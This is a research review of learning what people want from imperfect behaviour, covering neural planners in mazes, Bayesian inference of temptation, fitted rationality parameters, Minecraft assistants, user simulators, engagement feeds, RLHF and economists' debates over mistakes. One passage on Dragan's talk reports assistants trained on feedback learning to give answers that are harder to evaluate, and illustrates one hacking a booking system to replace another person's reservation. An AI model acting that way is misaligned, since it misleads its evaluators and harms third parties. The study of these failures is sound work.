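### Learning how a person plans

Shah and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn the bias from data instead. If it could work out the planning process of the student who misses deadlines, nobody would need to tell it about the planning fallacy. The impossibility theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so they looked for weak assumptions that might be enough.

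They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. They then tried two ways of narrowing the possibilities. In one, the robot already knows the person's reward functions for some of the tasks. In the other, it knows none of them but assumes the person is close to optimal.

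The robot models the person's planning with a *value iteration network*, a neural network structured like repeated Bellman updates. The network takes a map and a reward function and predicts what she will do. The robot can adjust the network until its predictions match her behaviour, or keep the network fixed and adjust the reward function.

With known rewards, the robot trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known reward functions and behaviour, then kept the network fixed and inferred the reward functions for 1,000 other tasks. Without known rewards, it first trained the network on 7,000 simulated examples of optimal planning and used it to make initial guesses about the reward functions in 8,000 tasks. It then adjusted the network and all the guesses together.

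The tasks were mazes on a 14-by-14 grid, with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Of the six simulated people, one was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where her steps would take her, and one was underconfident. The other two discounted hyperbolically. The naive one didn't foresee that a nearby reward would tempt her, and the sophisticated one took a detour to avoid the temptation. Each of the six also had a noisy version.

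The table shows how much of the maximum reward a robot earned by acting on what it had inferred, averaged over the six people in each group.

| How the robot modelled planning | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal planning | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
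| Network, learns by assuming near-optimality | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal planning | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

The networks that learned how the person planned did better on average than those with a fixed assumption about it. Known rewards helped most when the person was noisy, which fits Chan and colleagues' finding that noise can make a person's rewards easier to infer.

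The last row shows how much reward the robot lost by using the network. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation, the robot earned 98.1% of the maximum with the optimal person. The network that learned from known rewards earned 86.9%, and the one that assumed near-optimality earned 86.2% according to the paper's text or 88.5% according to its appendix. Approximate planning therefore lowered the reward by about ten percentage points even when the person had no bias. For the five people who were biased but not noisy, an exact planner that did not model their biases earned about 95%, while the networks trained to learn those biases earned about 87%.

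Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, at least until those planners improve. Their figures support this only for people who don't sometimes act at random. When people did, the exact planner treated their random steps as deliberate and often obtained less than half the maximum reward. They report no exact planner designed for such noise, so we can't tell from these results whether one would also have beaten the neural planners in that case.

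The assumption of near-optimality was essential. When the robot adjusted the network and the rewards together without first training on optimal examples, it earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. In new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions correctly, against 64% for the version that began with optimal planning. The exact planner earned 98% of the maximum but predicted only 26% of actions correctly, partly because several moves were often equally good. Choosing the model that best predicted behaviour would therefore have meant choosing the least helpful one.

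Shah and colleagues found that ignoring most biases did little harm when the planner was exact, whereas Chan and colleagues found that treating biases as noise was very harmful. Some of this difference is probably due to how the two papers measured success. Chan and colleagues used log loss, which penalises a robot for any doubt about the exact reward function. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, the robot could get nearly all the reward if it knew where the best square was, and most of the simulated people eventually went there, even if they took an odd route. Among the people without noise, the exact planner did worst with the short-sighted one, getting 87.5% of the possible reward, because she went straight to nearby rewards and never considered the best one.

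## Studies of real people and of products that learn from behaviour

Researchers can't know for certain what a real person wants, so studies of people rely on substitutes. Some researchers pay participants to pursue an assigned goal, but it may not bring the temptations that go with people's own goals. Others ask observers what someone else seems to want, but the observers may share a mistaken theory of behaviour. Others ask users afterwards whether they liked what they got, but people may misreport their own wishes.

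### How people explain other people's choices

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and short-sightedness together. It models many possible people, who differ in how much they like each restaurant in a small town, which restaurants they think are open, how erratic they are and how steeply they discount the future. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each of these possible people is, given the route a person walks through town.

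A short-sighted person may be naive, or sophisticated enough to foresee temptation, as in Shah and colleagues' mazes. In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, but the shortest way to the café goes past the doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, sets off that way and stops for doughnuts, while Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

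The same tastes can produce both walks. Suppose doughnuts are worth 6 at once and −4 a step later, while the café is worth 2 at once and 5 a step later. The café is better overall, with a total of 7 against 2. Suppose also that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. At the start, the doughnut shop is three steps away and worth 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70, and the café is five steps away and worth 2/6 + 5/7 ≈ 1.05, so Alice heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnuts are worth 6 − 4/2 = 4 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 2/3 + 5/4 ≈ 1.92, so she goes in. Beth foresees this and takes a detour. Her route to the café is seven steps, which lowers its value at the start to 2/8 + 5/9 ≈ 0.81, still more than the 0.70 for the doughnuts.

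Alice's route makes little sense if she only wanted doughnuts, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. The program therefore infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to have resisted them.

Evans and colleagues tested the program by comparing its inferences with those of people who saw the same walks. Among 120 people who knew that the walker usually went to the café, the most popular explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. Another 71 people, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program also favoured those explanations, because temptation produces these walks only if the restaurants' values fall within a narrow range.

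In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, and the café visit was Beth's detour. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. A version of the program without short-sightedness inferred a preference for doughnuts. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which is wide enough for the participants to have been evenly split, and the usual 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about 14. The result suggests that people don't simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one, but it doesn't suggest that most people favour the rare one.

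Beth's detour is such strong evidence because it inconveniences her and makes sense only if she distrusts her later self. The woman on the sofa would give the same kind of evidence if she hired a trainer.

The walkers were figures on a map, so nobody could check what they wanted. If people tend to misjudge each other in the same way, a program that matches their judgements will be wrong too. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for later work.

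### Measuring how reliable a person is

Ghosal and colleagues measured β instead of assuming it. They told each person which reward function to pursue, recorded her choices and found the β that made those choices most probable. The robot then used this β to infer other reward functions.

They fitted β separately for each type of feedback, since someone may compare two routes carefully but be clumsy at steering along one. The noise formula covers both tasks because comparing routes means choosing between two options, and giving a demonstration means choosing among many. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats six types of feedback, including ratings and corrections, as choices in this way.

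Seven people took part in the user study. Each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions, on a grid where the colour of a square determined its value. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. To infer one reward function, the robot used a β fitted to the same person's choices under the other four. This gave better inferences from demonstrations than the default β of 1, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which type of feedback to ask for, because it could ask people who demonstrated badly for comparisons instead.

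Seven people are too few to show which biases a fitted β can make up for, so the evidence on that comes from simulations. When the simulated people were short-sighted or cared mostly about the best moment, fitting β led to less regret than using the default, but often to far more than using a correct model of the bias. Fitting β did not help when they were too optimistic. When they were extremely short-sighted, the noise model described their behaviour well, but about equally well under every reward function, so a good fit did not show that the robot could tell what they wanted.

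When a designer can't measure β, Ghosal and colleagues recommend underestimating it. If the person never errs, her true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. If she does err, the probability of her choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

Calibration would change the robot's conclusion about the woman on the sofa. Suppose researchers knew that she wanted exercise and saw her go to the gym on three mornings out of ten. The best-fitting β would be ln(3/7) ≈ −0.85, or 0 if they ruled out negative values. With β at 0, the robot would learn nothing from her other mornings, which is better than becoming sure that she wants comfort. But the researchers would need a task in which they knew her goal and she still gave in as often as she does at home. If they paid her to go to the gym, they would know her goal, but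 she would probably also go more often.

### People who know that someone is learning from them

Milli and Dragan tested whether a robot should expect people to teach it, using data from an earlier experiment in which people were assigned goals. In that experiment, 60 online participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The other squares came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents per point.

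One group earned points only for their own route. The experimenters told the other group that a learner would study their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would also receive the learner's points. People in the second group were more likely to visit squares of several safe colours, and sometimes walked in loops over safe squares, as if to draw attention to them.

Each robot had to identify the correct reward function from a person's route. A robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than a literal robot did with people who were, as Milli and Dragan's theorem predicts. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching when people were trying to teach, though this difference could be due to chance. With simulated teachers, the robot that expected teaching had done better.

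Real teachers must therefore differ from the simulated ones, even though the simulation used a leading cognitive model with settings chosen to match these same participants. One reason may be that some people didn't teach when asked to. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the robot that expected teaching became about ten percentage points less accurate, falling to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. But the robot that expected teaching was still more accurate, so this explains only part of the result. The participants must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

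A blend of the two models predicted the participants' moves far better than either model alone, but a robot that used the blend was no better at inferring the reward function. Shah and colleagues saw something similar in their mazes, where the network that predicted behaviour best was the least helpful.

Milli and Dragan prove with a small example that a model can predict people's choices better yet be worse at inferring what they want. The same can be shown with exercise. Suppose nine people can each go to the gym, take a walk or stay on the sofa. Three want exercise, and two of them go to the gym while one walks. Six want comfort, and two of them walk while four stay on the sofa. An accurate robot's model uses these proportions. An inaccurate robot's model assumes that people who want comfort walk two times in three, so it predicts the nine choices less well. Both robots start with even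 odds between exercise and comfort. For each of the three walkers, the accurate robot's odds stay even, while the inaccurate robot's become 2 to 1 for comfort. Two of the three walkers do want comfort, so the inaccurate robot assigns a higher probability to the walkers' actual goals, 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.15 compared with 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125.

The inaccurate robot does better because the errors in its starting odds and its model of behaviour cancel out. Twice as many people want comfort as exercise, so both robots should have started with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of comfort. Correcting only the inaccurate robot's model of behaviour would make its inferences worse.

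### Building houses with an assistant

The games in these studies had only a few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in *Minecraft*, a video game in which players place and remove blocks. She sees a transparent blueprint of the house, but her assistant doesn't. They both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

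There are too many possible houses for the assistant to calculate its belief exactly. Instead, a neural network uses what has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm had to learn to predict and to act at the same time. Most of its early guesses lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing.

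The assistant learns by playing with a simulated person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways of simulating that person. Two of the simulations only tried to score points, and one of those approximated noisy rationality. Three imitated five people who were recorded building houses in 18 sessions, and the other three combined imitation with planning. The table compares real people with both simulations that only tried to score points, the best one that used imitation alone, and the best one that combined imitation with planning.

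| Simulated person | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-scorer, roughly noisily rational | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Point-scorer that plans ahead | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | | 42% | 95% |

The prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the simulation gave to a real person's next action. The game has over 20,000 possible actions. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, giving 20,000 actions equal probability would score about 9.9, so the roughly noisily rational simulation did worse than random guessing. It also built more than twice as fast as people do.

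Imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated until the simulated builder fell behind real ones. Imitation with planning predicted almost as well and built at about a human pace. Assistants trained with the two point-scoring models did worst when paired with other simulated people. Imitation also worked better when the model had access to earlier moves, which fits Laidlaw and Dragan's finding that people's mistakes in *Overcooked* are not independent.

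Sixteen people then took part in a study with the assistant that had trained on imitation with planning. Each built one house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with this assistant, with a program that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human player. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the assistant 3.1 on average, the imitating program 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it took down the rest of the extra layer.

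The study is good evidence that an assistant can work with real people's slips and inefficiency if its designers have data on how people behave. It is weaker evidence about systematic errors, because participants could see the blueprint throughout and nothing tempted them to build a different house. Imitation also depended on the blueprints, because the program learned how a person with a given goal behaves from recordings that included the goal, and a recording of the woman's mornings would not include her reward function.

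### Language models as stand-ins for users

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would try to help, and another language model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when it was unsure what the user wanted. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) instead uses a teacher program that sees the simulated user's beliefs and goals and writes good replies. The assistant learns to give similar replies without seeing those beliefs and goals.

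How well this works depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One user was a language model instructed to play a person. The other was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Each simulated user had a goal that the assistant couldn't see.

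In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing user was no better than the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons. The assistant trained with the simulated user that had learned from real messages won 58% against the untrained assistant and 57% against the one trained with the role-player. Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to the role-player being too cooperative and writing tidy, predictable messages, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

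Using a larger role-playing model did not clearly improve results on a benchmark of real conversations, but using a larger model trained on real messages did. The advantage of realistic users was greatest in creative writing and was not statistically significant in mathematics and programming, perhaps because success there depends less on working out what the user wants.

This supports the conclusion from *Minecraft* that training partners based on recordings of people work better than those based on assumptions about them. But another language model wrote the simulated users' goals by reading real conversations and summarising what each user seemed to want. If a user asked for help with the wrong thing, the summary would probably record it as her goal. The final test measured which assistant participants preferred, so a reply they liked but would later regret would count as a success.

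### Products that treat engagement as a sign of what people want

Social media feeds have been learning from behaviour on a far larger scale for years. They choose posts by predicting what a user will click on, reply to or linger over, and the companies that run them have their own interests, such as selling advertisements. They are therefore not CIRL agents, but they rely on a similar inference from what people do to what they want.

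Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this inference would cause trouble even if a company cared only about its users. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The guest may have loved them and want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. Refilling the bowl could make things worse, though refilling a salad bowl would be fine.

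In their model, a user has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a considered side, called system 2. After each post, her considered side still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the post appeals to her impulsive side, and she moves on to the next one without thinking. She can leave only when a post doesn't appeal to her impulsive side. The model treats her considered side's preferences as her real ones.

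Suppose the two probabilities are independent, a post she wants is worth 2 to her, and she could always spend the time on something else worth 1. She then reads an average of 1/(1 − q) posts she wants, with a net gain of 1 from each. Once she has had enough, she reads an average of p/(1 − p) more posts on impulse and loses 1 on each. The table shows what happens as the company changes its content.

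| Content | q | p | Posts per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| More satisfying | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 5 − 9 = −4 |

The more satisfying content and the more tempting content both lengthen her visits from 6 posts to 9, so a company that measures only visit length can't tell the two apart. The more satisfying content raises the value of a visit from 4 to 7, while the more tempting content lowers it to 1. In the last row, her considered side foresees that a visit will leave her worse off, so she stops coming. A company that kept making its content more tempting would see her visits lengthen until she suddenly quit, a pattern that Kleinberg and colleagues compare to giving up an addictive substance.

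The extra posts are a systematic error, so a company that averaged over millions of visits would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter in February 2023 to find out whether real feeds depart from what users say they want. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

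Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, but they liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's selection was also angrier (0.47), more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. So the algorithm does pick up on something that keeps people reading, but its political selections don't match what they say they want.

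Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's own answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

The effects are modest, and the audit covered only one short period. Participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. Their answers are also imperfect evidence of what they prefer, since people may enjoy angry tweets more than they admit. The audit can show that engagement and stated preferences differ in a consistent direction, but not how much of the difference is error.

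Platforms rarely have such answers, because few users fill in surveys or press a button to say that they don't want a post. Some researchers therefore look for behaviour that reflects more thought. Milli and colleagues describe a system that tracks whether people come back to a site, on the assumption that people think more about returning than about scrolling on. This is a simple error model, like trusting the woman's Sunday bookings more than what she does in the mornings.

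### Chat assistants and the people who rate them

Chat assistants learn from more deliberate choices than clicks. In RLHF, a program called a reward model scores each answer on the basis of people's comparisons. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

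P(A preferred to B) = exp(β r_A) / (exp(β r_A) + exp(β r_B))

This is noisy rationality with only two options. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β r_A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))), so only the difference between the scores matters. The formula cannot represent raters who prefer the worse answer most of the time.

Suppose seven raters in ten prefer a flattering answer to an equally accurate plain one, although on reflection all ten would prefer the plain one. With β = 1, the reward model scores the flattering answer ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 higher, and ten thousand more comparisons in the same proportion would not change this difference. The reward model treats the three good choices as mistakes, as the noise model did with the woman's three mornings at the gym. Training can then exaggerate the error, because an assistant that always aims for the highest score will flatter every time, even though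 only seven raters in ten chose the flattering answer.

Researchers can check whether raters' errors have this effect by using tasks with a known correct result. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) described research of this kind from Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere. After an assistant was trained on human feedback, its answers looked better to the evaluators but were actually worse. Dragan attributes this to the assistant learning to give answers that were harder for people to evaluate. This evidence is unusually direct because the raters and their mistakes were real and the researchers knew the right answers.

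Her other examples are illustrations, not measurements. Raters who don't know the facts may prefer a convincing answer to a true one. Someone with an addiction may approve of an assistant that goes along with it and give a lower rating to one that tells her to stop, even though she wants to be free of the addiction. A user who asks for a table at a full restaurant may approve when her name appears on the list, not knowing that the assistant hacked the booking system and replaced someone else's reservation. Showing this user what the assistant did would correct her approval, but more information would not help the person with the addiction, who already knows the relevant facts.

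A language model may already contain a good deal of information about such mistakes. Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it had no information that anyone cared about it. A current chatbot supplies that information when asked. She thinks asking models what people want is promising, but points out that their answers are still inconsistent. When she asked one whether it would make people merely believe they were happy if real improvements were too costly, it answered no when it had to explain its answer and yes when it didn't.

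Chat assistants trained in this way are not CIRL agents either, because training usually gives them a single reward function to maximise and they keep no belief about which others might be right. Dragan thinks that keeping a full range of possible reward functions would help with gaps in the feedback, but not with systematic bias. If popular answers happened to contain emojis, the assistant could remain unsure whether people liked the emojis or something else about the answers.

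## Disputes in economics and philosophy over what counts as a mistake

The Twitter audit showed that people's clicks and their survey answers disagree. To call either one a mistake, we need a standard for mistakes. Economists have argued about such standards since experiments first showed that real choices often depart from the textbook theory of rational choice. Behavioural welfare economists try to say what is good for people who choose inconsistently. Many of them try to infer what a person wants from choices that may contain errors, which is also the robot's task in the CIRL game.

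We can test each proposed standard on a smoker who says he wants to quit. In the morning, he turns down the offer of a cigarette that afternoon, but when the afternoon comes, he accepts one. He has read the health warnings and believes them.

### Choices that contradict each other

Traditional economics leaves little room for mistakes. Bernheim (2016) sums up its premises in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, our judgements follow stable and coherent preferences, and those preferences guide our choices. On these premises, the smoker's choices in the afternoon show that he wants to smoke, but his choices in the morning show that he doesn't, so his preferences can't be both stable and coherent.

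One standard treats inconsistent choices as a sign of a mistake. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) use several experiments to show that inconsistency reveals little about which choice is mistaken. In one, students who could choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students were given the mug first and asked at what prices they would sell it back, and their median was $7.12. Both groups could go home with the same things, so the difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

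In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. The smoker's choices have a similar pattern. Giving up either cigarettes or his resolutions would make him equally consistent.

Mistakes are easier to identify in a few cases. Energy companies sometimes sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that we can call this a mistake, because nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. We can rank the tariffs by price without relying on anyone's judgement, but we have no comparable way to rank an afternoon with a cigarette against one without.

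Whether two choices conflict also depends on how we describe them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that an economist could treat the time of choosing as part of the thing chosen. A cigarette chosen in the morning and one chosen in the afternoon would then be different goods, and a smoker could consistently reject one and want the other. With enough detail, though, every choice would be unique, and a helper could learn nothing from past choices about what to do next. So someone has to decide which details matter before anyone can check for consistency.

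### The Allais paradox

People also disagree about which kinds of consistency rationality requires. In a famous puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, people make two choices. In the first, Gamble 1 gives $500,000 for certain, while Gamble 2 gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, Gamble 3 gives an 11% chance of $500,000, while Gamble 4 gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

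No reward function explains both choices if the person maximises expected reward. Let winning nothing be worth 0, winning $500,000 be worth a, and winning $2,500,000 be worth b. Preferring Gamble 1 means a > 0.1b + 0.89a, which simplifies to 0.11a > 0.1b. Preferring Gamble 4 means 0.1b > 0.11a.

Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a standard foundation for expected utility theory, at first had these preferences himself. He then rewrote the gambles as prizes in a lottery with a hundred tickets.

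| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes, so he decided they were irrelevant. Without them, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. He decided he wouldn't give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and believed he had corrected an error.

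Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this is the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Savage had introduced a third choice and trusted his feelings about it more than his feelings about the first two. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would adopt Savage's view by showing them arguments for and against his axiom, and many kept breaking it. A robot that treated these choices as errors would apply a standard that some people reject even after considering it.

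Suppose someone always picks Gambles 1 and 4. Under the noise model, any reward function that makes one of these choices more probable makes the other less probable by at least as much, so the best fit gives each choice a probability of 50%, which requires b = 1.1a. The robot would infer that $2,500,000 is worth only 10% more to her than $500,000 and that she chooses at random, although she makes the same two choices every time.

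### What he would choose if he knew everything

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people reveal from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind to choose. He also thought that sadistic or resentful preferences should not count, which is a moral judgement rather than a test of whether someone has made a mistake.

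Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use a similar standard in *Nudge*, their book on how governments and companies can steer people towards better choices. They call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

More information wouldn't change much for the smoker, who already knows the risks. Complete self-control would make him keep his morning resolution only if his afternoon choice to smoke is a failure of self-control. If he has simply changed his mind by then, he might smoke even with perfect self-control.

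Infante and colleagues test Sunstein and Thaler's standard with a man called Joe, who is choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and tends to take whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. According to the standard, Joe really prefers whatever SuperReasoner would choose.

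SuperReasoner knows how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to decide how to weigh enjoyment against health, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that the facts must determine the answer. If the facts don't determine it, he has no reason to rank either food above the other, but like Joe he feels drawn to the one at the front. He breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it, so even a perfect reasoner's choice could depend on the cake's position.

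If a rational person must have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, arbitrarily if necessary. A helper could not find out which ranking he would invent, and that ranking would have little to do with what Joe wants now.

### Regret and later judgement

Another approach is to trust what people think when they look back. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a version of this in his response to Infante and colleagues. He thinks that if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can infer that his health and appearance matter more to him than the pleasure of sweets.

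Infante and colleagues answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016). They describe a Joe who cares about his health and appearance but also thinks that small pleasures matter. When he isn't hungry and is looking at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had gone to the cafeteria with too little money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Each regret reflects what he was paying attention to at the time. Asking Joe which situation best represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

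The smoker might regret his cigarettes when he wakes up coughing, and regret not having bought any when he runs out at a party. Bernheim and Rangel describe two ways to decide which choice to trust, and the choices alone can't show which way is right. Some would trust the earlier choice, because he makes it at a distance from whatever causes lapses of self-control. Others would trust the later one, because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is close and overthink it from a distance.

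This dispute matters a good deal for a helper. The earlier suggestion that a robot should give more weight to what the woman on the sofa books on a Sunday evening takes the first side. That may well be right for her, but having a clear head on Sunday doesn't make her a neutral judge of how tired she will be on Monday. Someone who plans a week of exercise after a large lunch can forget that rest matters to her too.

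### Preferences about one's own preferences

The smoker may also wish that he didn't want cigarettes. This is a preference about his own preferences, and a helper could count the craving as an error because the smoker rejects it. This standard has some advantages over regret, since it explains why he might pay for a treatment to remove the craving and distinguishes him from a man who smokes just as much and is content to do so.

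But people's preferences about their preferences can also conflict. The Joe in Infante and colleagues' reply thinks it is generally good to be resolute, but also that a person can follow old resolutions too rigidly. Each time he sees the cake, he has to decide whether to be resolute or spontaneous. Similarly, a smoker could want to be rid of his craving but not want to become someone who is always policing himself. A helper that ranked the wish to quit above everything else would ignore the second wish.

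A robot also can't safely let the more general preference win every time. Most people would say that their choice between two desserts shouldn't depend on a third that they don't take. But someone who doesn't want to look greedy may take the second-largest slice of cake, and will take a smaller one if the largest is gone. She has broken her own rule and would probably defend her choice. To handle this correctly, a robot would have to know when she wants the rule to apply, and perhaps also what she thinks of that preference.

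Some of these wishes may also come from other people. If everyone else at work has quit smoking, the man might say he wants to stop wanting cigarettes because he is tired of standing outside alone. A helper could learn this by asking about his reasons, but would then have to judge which reasons make the wish his own.

### Choices made under misleading conditions

Bernheim and Rangel base their standard on choices alone, to avoid asking what people really want. They separate each choice into the set of available options, X, and an *ancillary condition*, d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect what the person does but that a planner would treat as irrelevant to what is good for her, such as where the cake is placed or when she decides. They say that x is *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any condition that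 counts.

This relation can leave many pairs of options unranked, but it is never circular, unlike the preferences in the earlier example. Bernheim describes someone who would accept different sums between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put. If there is no reason to distrust any of these answers, the economist concludes that owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person, and doesn't try to narrow the range.

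The rule does not rank the smoker's options. He chooses not to smoke under one condition and to smoke under another, so neither option is unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an economist to delete suspect choices from the record. As Infante and colleagues describe this step, a choice is suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out the action he wanted.

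If craving is an impairment of this kind, the helper discards the afternoon choices and concludes that he wants to quit. But the last part of the test is hard to apply here, because we can say that craving stopped him from doing what he desired only if we already know that he desired to quit. The test is easier to apply to attention and information, because an experimenter can check whether someone noticed an option or understood what it was without knowing whether he liked it.

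Bernheim later criticised common definitions of mistakes for a similar circularity. Under these definitions, a mistake is a choice that conflicts with a person's true preferences, but those preferences are inferred from the choices that aren't mistakes. He proposes questioning a choice only when the person misunderstands what the options lead to. In his example, Norma is choosing between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She picks the yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas, which she likes better than apples. Her choice of box is a mistake because she would have taken the apples if she had looked inside. If she knows exactly what apples and pears are like and prefers apples, an economist who thinks she should prefer pears merely disagrees with her.

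This standard clearly covers the man on his way to the closed noodle shop. It would also cover the smoker if he wrongly expected quitting to be easy next year. But if he understands what each cigarette does to him and still wants it every afternoon, the standard gives a helper no grounds for discarding those choices.

The gym members studied by DellaVigna and Malmendier went less than half as often as they had predicted, so many seem to have misunderstood what their contracts would lead to. By Bernheim's standard, signing the contract may therefore have been a mistake. Someone who later skips a morning workout, knowing what the gym is like and what another missed morning will do to her, may not be making one.

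### Whether there is a rational agent underneath

Despite their differences, many behavioural economists start with a person's inconsistent choices, remove the effect of errors, and treat what is left as their real preferences. Infante and colleagues, following Hausman, call this *preference purification*.

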